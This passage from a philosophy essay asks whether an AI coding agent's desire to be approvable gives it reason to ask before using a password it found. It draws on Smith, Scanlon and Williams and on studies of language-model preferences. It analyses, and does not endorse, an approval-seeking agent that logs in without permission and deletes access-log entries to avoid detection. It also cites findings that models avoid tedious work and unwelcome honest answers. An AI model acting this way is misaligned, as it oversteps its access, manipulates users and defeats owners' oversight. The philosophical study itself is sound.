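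The relevant facts are those that would change the audience's reaction, such as where the password came from and whether the user had ever granted access. If Smith is right about motives, they also include why the agent acted as it did. The user would think less of the agent if she learned that it had asked only because it had noticed a monitoring program, rather than because the database was hers.

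Without the condition about manipulation, an agent could become approvable by manipulating its audience. It might spend weeks telling the user that good engineers use whatever passwords they find, and she might then approve of the login with full knowledge of what happened. Under the condition, approvability depends on what she would think if the agent had not manipulated her.

The line between manipulation and persuasion is not always clear. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, mentions a suggestion of Williams's that could help. Williams thought that advice is not manipulative if it is truthful and comes from the adviser's best understanding of what the other person wants and needs. The agent's campaign fails that test because it serves the agent's convenience. An agent that openly explained the drawbacks of waiting and left the decision to the user would pass.

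### Wanting only to be approved of

An agent that wants to be approved of wants people to actually regard it favourably, whatever they know. Suppose the user has a 0.2 probability of discovering an unauthorised login, and that she will disapprove if she discovers it and otherwise be pleased with the agent. Using the credentials then gives the agent a 0.8 chance of approval. The other numbers are the same as in the earlier calculation, including the 0.95 chance of approval if the agent asks.

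| | Finishing on time | Being approved of |
|---|---|---|
| Using the credentials | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Asking the user | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 0.50 in favour of using them | 0.15 in favour of asking |

If the agent's desire for approval and its desire to finish both have a strength of 1, the reason to use the credentials weighs 0.50 and the reason to ask weighs 0.15, so the agent ought to log in. When the desire was to be approvable, the reason to ask weighed 0.85, so the agent ought to have asked. The user's claim to her database is the same in both cases. With a desire for approval, the agent ought to ask only if that desire is more than 3.3 times as strong as its desire to finish.

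The user could strengthen the agent's reason to ask by watching more closely. If she discovers the login with probability *d*, using the credentials gives a 1 − *d* chance of approval, and asking improves on that by 0.95 − (1 − *d*), or *d* − 0.05. If the desires are equally strong, the two reasons balance when *d* is 0.55. So she can count on this agent having enough reason to ask only if she is more likely than not to catch it. The chance that a login is approvable does not depend on *d*, since an informed audience would object to a hidden login as much as to a discovered one.

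The agent could also make discovery less likely. Suppose deleting an entry in the access log reduces *d* to 0.02. Logging in now gives a 0.98 chance of approval, which is higher than the chance from asking. However we think reasons should be weighed, the desire for approval now gives the agent a reason to log in and cover its tracks rather than ask. This is what Smith feared from people who wanted only approval. An agent that wants to be approvable gains nothing by deleting the entry, and probably loses something, because informed people would disapprove of the deletion too.

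### Scanlon's desire to justify oneself

T. M. Scanlon proposed a similar desire in "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). As Joshua Cohen reports, Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. On this view, lying and stealing are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them, so you can't justify lying or stealing to others. In 1982, Scanlon thought that we are moved to avoid wrongdoing by a desire to be able to justify our actions to others in this way.

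This works well for the credentials example. A user could reasonably reject a principle that lets agents use any password they come across, since she would have to search all her files for passwords before giving an agent access to them. Requiring agents to ask takes some time but leaves owners in control. If the coding agent had Scanlon's desire, it would have a reason to ask.

Scanlon requires the agreement to be informed and unforced, much as the audience must know the facts and be free of manipulation. But the desire he describes is not quite a desire to be approvable. An irritable user who knew all the facts might still disapprove of an agent for asking one sensible question. The agent would then be less approvable to her, even though it could justify the question. Scanlon's desire is less affected by unreasonable people, but only because it already includes the idea of what is reasonable.

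In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that desires do not give us reasons, so he could no longer base morality on a desire. Roughly, he thinks that someone who wants a thing usually sees something in its favour, and that this, rather than the wanting, provides the reason. A person wants to be able to justify herself to others because she thinks it worthwhile to live with them on terms they can accept. If it is worthwhile, she has a reason to do so whether or not she wants to. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, notes that what Scanlon once called moral motivation remains central throughout his work. He changed his mind about where the reason comes from, but still thought it important that we be able to justify ourselves to one another.

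If the later Scanlon is right, premise 1 is unnecessary, because an agent could have the reason without the desire. The desire theorist can agree that people usually see something that counts in favor of what they want, and answer that seeing it this way is part of wanting it. That explains why reasons seem to come first, but it doesn't show that the desire gives the reason. To show that, the desire theorist still needs an argument like Schroeder's from Ronnie and Bradley.

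### Respect and blame

Williams discussed a related desire in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), where he applied his view of reasons to the practice of blaming people. When we blame someone, we usually imply that they had a reason to act differently, but on Williams's view this is often false. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping people waiting may have had no reason to be on time.

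Williams thought that blame could still work on such a man if he wanted to be respected by people he respects. Suppose a colleague he admires tells him angrily that he should have been on time. Now that he knows what she expects, his desire for her respect gives him a reason to be punctual. Bagley quotes Williams as conceding that the man may at first have had no reason, "yet in a way it has now become true" that he did. Williams calls such blame "proleptic", because it treats someone as already having a reason that the blame helps to give him. According to Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, Williams sees this as a useful fiction that helps to bring people into the moral community.

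Unlike a mere desire for approval, the desire to be respected by people one respects gives an agent no reason to please just anyone. This matters if some of the people giving it instructions are malicious. But it is still a desire for actual respect, which the agent might secure by deleting the log. Combining Williams's idea with Smith's would solve this problem, because the agent would then want to be the kind of agent that the people it respects would respect if they knew the facts.

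The combined desire also gives the agent its reason earlier than Williams's latecomer gets his. The latecomer gets his reason when his colleague's anger makes him see what she expects. An agent that wants to be approvable has a reason to ask before anyone complains, because the user would disapprove of the login whether or not she found out about it.

Bagley thinks that Williams's desire is too shallow to explain the blame that matters most to us. He illustrates this blame with a scene from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox refuses to let his wife Margaret and her sister Helen spend a night in his late first wife's house, because Helen has had a lover. Henry was himself unfaithful to his first wife, and Margaret, furious, demands that he see the connection. She wants him to recognise that he is being cruel and unfair, not to give way just to restore peace at home.

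Such anger is puzzling. If Henry's values already supported letting the sisters stay, he has made a mistake, and Margaret need only point it out. If his values ruled it out, he is what Williams called a "hard case", someone who could not reason his way to seeing her point, so there is little sense in pleading with him. Bagley replies that Henry's values may not settle the matter, just as the meaning of "bald" doesn't settle whether some people are bald. Some people count as bald on any definition and others on none, but for the rest it depends which definition we choose. Henry cares about authority, his family and humane conduct, but there are several acceptable ways to make these commitments precise, and Margaret's point counts heavily on only some of them. Her anger forces him to decide, and when he decides against her, she prepares to leave him.

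Bagley gives some role to caring about dealing with certain people by standards that both sides recognise, though he doesn't base his account on the related desire for respect. He distinguishes this concern from wanting to meet those people's expectations. Someone who definitely has it will be inclined to accept a complaint like Margaret's, even when his other values leave open whether to accept it. The same might be true of an agent that wants to be approvable. Its other goals might not settle how much an owner's control matters compared with a deadline, and wanting to be approvable could lead it to take the owner's objection seriously.

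### Is the argument circular?

Smith describes the desire as one to be "what ought to be approved of". If "approvable" means this, premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since people presumably ought to disapprove when someone flouts a legitimate demand. But the argument then explains the agent's reason to ask by assuming that people ought to approve of its asking. A desire theorist who hopes to explain every reason by a desire has to explain that "ought" too. The explanation could even be circular. If the user ought to approve because she herself wants to be approvable to other people, her reason depends on what those people ought to approve of, and so on.

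Ben-Moshe avoids this by defining the standard in terms of how people would react. He compares moral judgment to seeing colours. To find out whether something is red, we ask people with healthy eyes to look at it in daylight. We can describe these conditions without first saying which things are red. Similarly, we can say what it is to know the facts and to be impartial without first saying what deserves approval. Ben-Moshe adds in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that people's reactions outside the right conditions don't set the standard. The definition of "approvable" as what an informed and unmanipulated audience would approve of takes the same form.

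The desire theorist could also keep Smith's wording but make a weaker claim, that the agent's desire explains only why the user's legitimate demand gives this agent a reason. Someone who wants to be a good doctor has a reason to study anatomy. Her desire explains why she has this reason, but it doesn't create the standards of good medicine. Similarly, the user's demand might be legitimate because she owns the database, or because she reasonably relies on others in the way Breakey describes. This view is consistent, but it doesn't explain legitimacy itself. Opponents will ask why the facts that make the demand legitimate can't give the agent a reason directly.

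### When the audience has bad values

We could avoid talk of what people ought to approve of by relying on what they actually expect. W. T. Jones, in *Moral obligations and social expectations*, tries to explain the sense of duty by social roles and the expectations attached to them, without appealing to any moral law or principle. But some roles and some societies come with terrible expectations.

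A firm's staff might all think it acceptable to sell customers' private records, even though they know exactly what this does to the customers and nobody has manipulated them. They would then approve of an agent that helped with the sale. Premise 2 would still be true, because the customers legitimately expect privacy and would disapprove. But 3 does not follow from 2, because if the staff are also part of the audience and outnumber the customers, keeping the records private may not make the agent more approvable overall.

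Trusting one's own imagination instead of one's colleagues might not help, because one may imagine a spectator with the wrong standards. *Adam Smith and the wealth-worshipping spectator* attributes this mistake to people who devote their lives to getting rich. On this interpretation of Smith, they sincerely want to deserve recognition for excellence, but they grew up in a society that worships wealth, and the spectator they imagine has the same values.

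Ben-Moshe replies by distinguishing two spectators. A societal spectator applies a particular society's standards fairly and with full knowledge. A universal spectator can judge the standards themselves, because it takes everyone's interests and perspectives into account. In 1930s Germany, he says, a societal spectator might have accepted many of the prevailing standards, but a universal one would have ruled out the discriminatory ones. If the agent wants to be approvable to a universal spectator, the staff's views can't prevail over the customers' just because more people hold them.

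This rescues the step to 3 but raises two problems. Taking everyone's interests into account sounds like a moral requirement, and a critic could say that the account makes the audience fair in order to get fair results. The desire also becomes less familiar. Most people want to be approvable to people somewhat like those they know, and fewer have wondered what a judge of all societies would think of them. Ben-Moshe recognises that the spectator has to be accessible to ordinary people, or they would have no idea why its verdicts should concern them. His best defence is probably that the universal spectator only extends what people already do when they discount an ignorant or biased judge.

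Idealising the audience could also make real people matter too little. According to Moral Apologetics' *Robert Adams, Finite and Infinite Goods, Chapter 10 Obligation, Part III*, the philosopher Robert Adams thinks that obligations depend on the good demands people actually make of us, not just on those they could make. It does seem to matter that this particular user wants to control access to this database. The defender of approvability can agree, since an informed audience would know what she demands, and a spectator who took everyone's perspective into account would hardly overlook hers.

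### Caring about the person or about one's standing

The argument may supply the wrong kind of reason even if every step is correct. When a friend is in hospital, you should visit because he is lonely, and he might be hurt to learn that you came to be the sort of person others would approve of. An agent that asks the user because it wants to be approvable might seem similarly preoccupied with itself.

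Bagley raises a version of this objection against Williams. Suppose you want to be the sort of person whom the school's star quarterback would esteem. You have a reason to avoid whatever he would disapprove of, even if his expectations are silly. You might wear the school colours on game day because you would be ashamed to disappoint him. Similarly, people who apologise by saying "if I knew it bothered you so much, I wouldn't have done it" tend to annoy us, because they treat our reasons for being bothered as irrelevant. The quarterback example applies to being approvable as well as to being approved of, because you want to be someone he would esteem even if he never notices what you wear.

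A desire theorist can reply that the agent need not think about the desire, and may think only about the user and her database. This removes part of the worry, but the quarterback's admirer may also think only about which shirt to wear, and not about the desire behind the choice.

A better reply is that an agent preoccupied with its own standing would not be very approvable. Smith's point about motives applies here, because people who knew everything about the agent would know why it asked. The user would probably prefer an agent that cared whether a stranger was in her records to one that was only looking after its image. So the desire to be approvable gives the agent a reason to care about the user for her own sake. Nothing similar follows in the quarterback's case, since he may not mind why people wear the school colours. Smith also thinks we first admire good conduct in other people,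 and then want to be admirable for the same things. Someone who acquires the desire this way already values something besides his own standing.

A defender of the Humean approach could instead give up the desire to be approvable. *Everywhere Chimerical* (Dannenberg 2021) develops Hume's idea that people with a healthy sense of obligation know what others may demand of them under the rules of practices such as promising and property. They follow those rules out of a deep regard for the practices, which they have come to feel are important to human life. They also take pride in being faithful or honest, but this self-regard isn't why the practices matter to them. For the coding agent, the corresponding motive would be regard for the practice of leaving access to the owner.

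Regard for a practice seems less self-absorbed than wanting to be approvable, but it depends more on a rule that covers the case. Rules about property, for example, developed long before anyone had to decide what software may do with a forgotten password, so they may not cover it. An agent that wants to be approvable can consider how the people affected would react, even where there is no settled practice.

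### Agents who don't have the desire

Premise 1 is false of some people. Ben-Moshe claims only that most people want to be worthy of approval. Tsai describes a range of people whom one might blame, from those who care a great deal about the moral considerations at stake to those who care about neither these considerations nor other people's opinions. Between them are people who don't care about morality but do care what others think. Williams's kind of blame might influence these people, but it can't influence someone who cares about neither. If that person also lacks the desire to be approvable, the argument gives him no reason to meet anyone's expectations.

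Desire theorists can make the exceptions rarer. Bagley's discussion of Henry suggests that we should hesitate to call someone a hard case, because his values may still be unsettled. But Tsai warns that the further apart two people's moral outlooks are, the more closely effective blame resembles manipulation or coercion. Someone who goes along with a demand only because others have shamed him may have acquired a reason to avoid being shamed without wanting to be approvable.

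For real hard cases, the consistent answer is to accept that they lack the reason. We can still distrust them, protect ourselves from them and regret what they are like. Bagley asks why we shouldn't say that they deserve resentment precisely because they lack reasons that, from our point of view, they ought to have. We would then be criticizing a thief for lacking a reason to leave your money alone, rather than telling him that he had one. Many of us believe he did have one, and believers in external reasons can say so.

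Weak desires raise a further difficulty. If the weight of a reason depends on the strength of the desire, someone who barely wants to be approvable has only a slight reason to keep even the most serious promise. Alternatively, the reason may require some desire without its weight depending on how strong that desire is. Sen and Williams point out a problem with similar views about value, on which a thing must give someone some utility to matter, but how much it matters doesn't depend on how much utility it gives. Such a thing can be highly valuable when the utility is minute and worthless when the utility falls to zero. Likewise, an agent with the faintest wish to be approvable could have a weighty reason to keep out of the database, and lose that reason entirely if the wish disappeared.

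If Smith and Ben-Moshe are right about what people want, these problems arise for human beings mostly in unusual cases. We have no comparable reason to assume that a coding agent wants to be approvable, or that it wants anything at all.

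## Can a system trained by machine learning have desires at all?

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and a learned agent can meet one theory's criteria but not another's. According to Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), most philosophers since Hume have assumed that to desire something is to be moved to bring it about. The main alternative, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that to desire something is to see it as good. Other theories tie desire to learning, to feeling, or to a living thing's need to maintain itself.

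The answer may also depend on the kind of system. A trainee is an agent still in training. A frozen agent, like the one in the credentials example, has weights that no longer change. A continual learner keeps learning after developers deploy it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI* (a working paper updated in July 2026), mention recent progress with "test-time training", which lets an agent adapt while it works.

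### Desires as dispositions to act

On the simplest motivational theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) applies this theory to Tesber, an imaginary self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. If Tesber tends to do whatever it calculates will earn the most, it wants profit. It wants profit for its own sake if this tendency doesn't depend on a more basic one.

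The frozen agent can meet this condition, because freezing the weights fixes its dispositions without removing them. We could find out what it wants by varying what it believes. If it wants to finish the repair, it should look for another way in when it learns that the password has expired. If it wants to stay within what the user allows, it should behave differently once it learns that she has granted access, but not when it learns that she can't see the access log. An agent that sends a query whenever the word "password" appears would fail these tests. A trainee that starts from nothing acts more or less at random at first and acquires desires gradually. A continual learner has desires too, though they may change during the job.

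Altehenger and colleagues reject the objection that these systems have no beliefs because beliefs must play a special part in producing speech. They argue that this requirement would also deny desires to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. The objection is also weak against language models, since they put into words much of what they represent.

A more serious worry is that a language model's dispositions depend heavily on its instructions. If a user tells the same network to break into the database as a security test, it may try to do so. Perhaps it has a lasting desire to follow instructions, or perhaps instructions give it temporary desires, much as people want hotels while playing Monopoly. Either way it has a desire, but only a disposition that survives a change of instructions could give it a lasting reason to respect people's legitimate expectations.

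On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause the relevant behaviour. Evolution can give a state its function, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that learning or design can too. The frozen agent also has desires on this theory, because its network's states can keep the functions that training gave them, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood whether or not natural selection is still acting on hearts.

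### Desires as the best explanation of behaviour

According to Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict or understand what it does. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this idea for the lowest level of agency. A chess program has goals, because "it's after your queen" may be the best way to predict its next move, whereas a pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. Dung adds that such goals are real patterns in behaviour and don't exist only for the person interpreting it.

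All three of our systems have goals in this sense, but it is harder to say what those goals are. Dung suggests that a language model's goal is to predict text accurately. That fits a network that has only been pretrained, but "it wants to finish the repair" better predicts what the coding agent will do at midnight. To justify saying that the agent wants to be approvable, we would need cases in which this description predicts behaviour that "it wants approval" does not. For example, the agent might leave the log alone when deleting an entry would hide an unauthorised login. If no behaviour could distinguish the two descriptions, an interpretationist may have to say that there is no fact about which is true.

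Dung thinks there is more to agency than predictability. He measures it on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. To be highly goal-directed, a system must represent how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them. A habitual system has only learned which actions tend to have good results. For example, an agent that has learned a rule against using passwords it comes across is habitual. It would be goal-directed if it worked out that logging in would take control away from the owner and counted this against doing it.

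ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, acts only when prompted and produces only text, so it scores low on autonomy and efficacy. A coding agent that runs commands all night scores higher on both, although its network may be similar.

### Desires as part of a learning system

According to the reward theory of Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (not Mark Schroeder, who writes about reasons), a desire is part of a learning system. To want something for its own sake is to have a reward system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. Altehenger and colleagues give the example of Louis dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles, which he didn't fully expect. Seeing the smile makes a learning signal more likely, and the signal strengthens the link between seeing her step and making his own. On this theory, Louis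 wants people to smile at him because his learning system works this way.

On this theory, neither acting nor feeling makes something a desire. Tan (2019) concludes in *Can Machines Have Desires?* that some reinforcement learners could have desires without emotions, provided they can represent things in the right way.

That proviso matters for the trainee because, when the reward comes from an automatic test, the test program registers the result, and the network may not represent it at all before its weights change. Any desire would then belong, if to anything, to a larger system that includes the test program and the learning algorithm. Tan's example is a better candidate. It is an actor-critic learner, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going, so the learner's own estimates help produce the learning signal.

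If we take the theory's definition literally, the frozen agent wants nothing for its own sake. Suppose the user wakes up and thanks it for asking. The agent registers her thanks, but no learning signal follows and no connection in the network becomes stronger. A desire theorist about reasons would then have to say that the agent has no reasons. Yet a continual learner might go through exactly the same steps tonight and have a reason to ask, so an agent's reasons would depend on whether somebody had switched learning off.

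A defender could reply that a reward system doesn't have to be active all the time, since people presumably go on wanting things when they are learning nothing. But people still have a reward system at those moments. The frozen agent usually doesn't, because the learning algorithm is part of the developer's training software, which doesn't run on the user's machine.

A frozen agent can still learn within a session, which might support the case that it has desires. If a command fails, the agent can read the error message and avoid that command for the rest of the session. Some internal signal might mark the failure and change what the agent is likely to do next, and that could be close enough to a reward system. But the agent may simply have inferred that the command doesn't work on this machine, which is different from finding something rewarding.

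We could also take the frozen agent as evidence against the theory. Suppose an injury leaves a woman unable to learn from rewards but changes nothing else about her. She still crosses the room for a glass of water and complains if someone takes it away. It would be strange to say that she doesn't want the water. Her case suggests that reward learning produces and updates desires, but that desires can persist without it.

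Chai and Railton count learning as one of seven capacities that make up agency, along with representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about value, making decisions, planning, and doing all this independently. They think models that stop changing after training are not good enough for new environments. But these capacities come in degrees, so on their view an agent frozen after training would have a weaker form of agency rather than none. Their account of what freezing does to an agent is more believable, though they don't offer a theory of desire.

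### Blaming a taxi

Altehenger and colleagues discuss desire because they want to know whether AI systems can be blameworthy. By this they mean only that it is fitting to think badly of someone for an action and to disapprove of it, whether or not they deserve punishment. In one example, a self-driving car called Tesber detects a man lying in a narrow lane late at night. It can't drive around him, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so it runs him over. A human driver who did this to save time would be ruthless. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that people are blameworthy for an action if they did it because they lacked a desire for something right, such as the desire to avoid killing, which Tesber lacks.

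An absence explains something only if the missing thing could easily have been there. A harvest may fail because it didn't rain, but not because aliens didn't make every creature on Earth immortal. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing, and it would have stopped if they had. A toddler or a dog couldn't easily have had such a desire, so Altehenger and colleagues think their argument doesn't imply that toddlers and dogs are blameworthy.

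Altehenger and colleagues imagine Tesber as a reinforcement learner. According to the reward theory, if its owner froze its weights, it would no longer want profit, and no desire would make sense of why it ran the man over. A taxi company could then make its whole fleet blameless by switching off learning, which is hard to believe. Altehenger and colleagues can avoid this result by relying on the motivational theory, which they also discuss. On that theory, a frozen Tesber is as ruthless as before.

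Even if Tesber is blameworthy, a desire theorist would say that it had no reason to stop unless stopping served its desires. This modest kind of blame is consistent with that view, because it criticizes Tesber for what it fails to care about, like the criticism Bagley suggested for hard cases.

### Feeling

On a feeling-based theory, wanting something to be true roughly means being disposed to feel pleasure when you come to believe it is. Altehenger and colleagues point out that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that AI systems have feelings. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experiences, and describe a chatbot's supportiveness as a shallow simulation. So on this theory, all three of our systems probably lack desires. The trainee's rewards don't change this, because a number in a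 training program isn't evidence of pleasure.

Desire probably doesn't require pleasure, even in people. Someone so depressed that nothing pleases her may still want her children to be safe, and so have a reason to lock the medicine cabinet. That reason doesn't depend on the distress she would feel if they were hurt, because she would still have it if she had become too numb for distress, as long as she cared enough to lock the cabinet.

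### Having something at stake

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) treat a bacterium's search for the food it needs to survive as agency in its most basic form. In their view, an agent moves towards states that are good for it and away from those that threaten its survival. They argue that current AI systems have only apparent goals, because they pursue objectives that people specified and can't adapt as living things do. The continual learner partly escapes this criticism, since it does adapt. But it doesn't starve if it repairs the program badly, and the frozen agent's weights stay the same whatever happens.

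*Desire homuncularism*, a talk building on a late suggestion of Dennett's and work by Terrence Deacon, adds that a system really cares about something only if it has parts that care in simpler ways. The speaker compares a company with a volunteer club. A company still pursues profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims change with its members because they come from the members' own aims. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive each member separately, while a false spreadsheet entry might be enough to satisfy the company's profit motive. Language models may be more like the company. In Keith Frankish's phrase, they may be "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they know a great deal but want nothing.

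Being hard to fool matters for wanting to be approvable. If a forged record of the user's approval would completely satisfy an agent, it wants the record rather than the approval. But an agent could avoid this without having parts that care. For example, it could use several independent ways to check what the user thinks, and treat tampering with any of them as a failure.

Requiring an agent to have something at stake before it can have desires also seems too strict. A woman may want a rare orchid to survive in a valley she will never visit, even though nothing in her own life depends on it. A stake theorist could reply that she needs something at stake in general, not in every desire. But then it is unclear what a general stake, such as her need to eat, contributes to her wanting the orchid to survive.

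| Theory of desire | Trainee | Frozen agent | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Yes, once its behaviour settles | Yes | Yes |
| Best explanation of behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward learning | Yes, if it represents what earns the reward | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |
| Feeling | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Something at stake | No | No | No, though it comes closer |

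The motivational theory is probably the best theory of desire for someone who explains reasons in terms of desires. If Ronnie is disposed to seek out dancing and Bradley to avoid it, that is enough to explain why they have different reasons. Whether Ronnie is still learning from rewards seems irrelevant.

### Whose desire would it be?

Developers train one network and then run many copies of it at once, each with its own instructions and conversation record. While one copy is deciding whether to use the password, another may be helping the user's competitor. The network also presents a character, usually a helpful assistant, and will play others on request. If the coding agent wants something, the desire could belong to the network, the copy or the character.

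The reward theory suggests that the network has the desires, because training changes the network. But if the network had every copy's goals, it would want both the user and her competitor to win the same contract when copies work for each of them. The copy is a better candidate for having the reason to ask, since it found the password and can send the message. Its dispositions depend on the network's weights and on what it has read tonight. Two copies can be disposed to act in the same way while each has its own desire.

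When a network writes lines for a burglar in a story, the burglar's wishes affect only what happens in the story, so there is no need to say that anything wants the jewels. The assistant's apparent wishes, however, determine which commands run on the user's computer. On the motivational theory, this is enough to make them real desires, and they belong to the copy of the network that is playing the assistant. If the burglar's aims started to control the commands, that copy would have a burglar's desires for as long as this lasted.

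The character that developers describe may not be a good guide to these dispositions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models largely behave like the persona they are imitating. But in the paper's own experiments, models avoided tedious work when they could, which one would not expect of a helpful assistant.

Who has the desire matters more for approvability than for most other things an agent could want. Two agents that want the user's records to be safe want the same thing, whereas an agent that wants to be approvable wants something about itself. If "itself" includes every copy of the network, whether the agent gets what it wants depends partly on what another copy did with someone else's password. If it includes only this copy, the agent may no longer be running when the user reads its message. It would still have had a reason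 to ask the user, because being approvable doesn't depend on whether anyone ever reacts.

Chai and Railton note that it is often hard to identify the AI agent responsible for something, because several agents may take part in one process, and developers keep updating and replacing them. They suggest treating AI agents somewhat like companies, which the law holds to norms even though they have no unified psyche. This may help with accountability, but it doesn't settle whether AI agents have desires, since we can fine a company without deciding whether it has any.

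### Are language models' preferences coherent?

If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits its choices, and it is hard to say what it wants. A model that chose between each pair by tossing a coin would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which outcome they would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1 per cent.

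They also tested whether a utility function could summarise the choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and set the probability of choosing *x* over *y* to

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the networks' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models. This is some evidence that the networks represent certain outcomes as better than others, which is roughly what a desire is on the view that goes back to Aristotle.

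To see whether the utilities guided less restricted choices, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these choices were hypothetical, and people often don't do what they say they would. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that the same is true of language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

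Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pick the other question about 86 per cent of the time. Whether training on human approval causes this avoidance is a separate question.

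More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. But some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Among the 14 models without such a strong tendency, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which is not statistically significant. In a further experiment with tasks from various occupations, the correlation weakened to −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but a model that always picks the first option may have no preferences at all, rather than conflicting ones.

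Making models do the tasks they choose is better than asking them hypothetical questions, but it gives them an incentive to choose carefully only if they already care which task they do.

A desire should also lead an agent to take steps that nobody has set out for it. Someone who hates filing will look for ways to avoid it even when nobody offers them a different job. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences as incentives, and found no reliable effect. This suggests that a model can consistently choose one thing over another without being inclined to work for it. But when Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" and some tools, the more capable ones took more steps and explored more topics. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns. This looks more like pursuing something,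 though the models were also following an instruction to do as they liked.

We can't settle the matter by asking the models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models make decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis and state how probable they thought the unknown facts were. They worked out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for these decisions to make sense. Many models were somewhat coherent, but they had significant trouble describing the priorities their decisions implied and adopting priorities a user gave them. A coding agent's statement that it wants to be approvable is therefore weak evidence that it does.

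### Does a chess program have reasons?

If a disposition to act is enough for a desire, a chess program wants to win. On Mark Schroeder's definition, the fact that your queen is undefended is then a reason for the program to take it. Many people would find this absurd. And if a chess program has reasons in just the same way as a coding agent, the coding agent's reason to ask seems less interesting.

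A desire theorist could accept that the chess program has a reason to take the queen. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that even a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent of a limited kind, and having a reason in this sense doesn't give the program any claim on us. But we could say more simply that taking the queen is a good way to win. That is true whether or not the program has any reasons, so the desire theorist needs to explain what we add by saying that it has one.

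We could also require more for a desire than a disposition. Dung's distinction between goal-directed and habitual systems doesn't rule out chess programs, since many of them score possible positions and work out which moves lead to them. Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners that plan in a similar way act for reasons. Dung thinks that acting for reasons also requires beliefs, and that a system has beliefs only if it can revise its information in light of evidence and combine it with different goals. The chess program's information about your queen serves only the goal of winning, but the coding agent can use the fact that the user owns the database to decide whether to log in, whom to ask, or what to put in its report. If desires also require this flexibility, the coding agent may have them while the chess program does not, and we don't have to settle whether either feels anything.

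Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, though he leaves open whether this is strictly necessary. Merely having a reason does not require this ability, since a toddler has a reason not to touch a hot stove long before she can think about her reasons.

Even if the chess program does have reasons, they have nothing to do with legitimate expectations. Suppose you and a friend agree that either of you may take back one careless move, and she then asks a chess program to finish the game for her. You can legitimately expect to be allowed to take back a move, but the program can't represent your agreement, so nothing it wants could depend on that agreement. To want to be approvable, a system must be able to represent what people know and how they would react if they knew more. Chai and Railton report that researchers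 disagree about whether large language models understand other minds or only pick up on superficial patterns. But even a model that knew exactly how an informed user would react might not care about that reaction.

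## Does training on human approval produce a desire to be approvable?

Developers already reward learned agents for behaviour that people approve of. This training might give agents a desire to be approvable, or it might only teach them to seem approvable. Children whose parents praise honesty often come to care about honesty, but some learn only to seem honest, and their parents praise them just as warmly until catching them in a lie.

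### What reward leaves open

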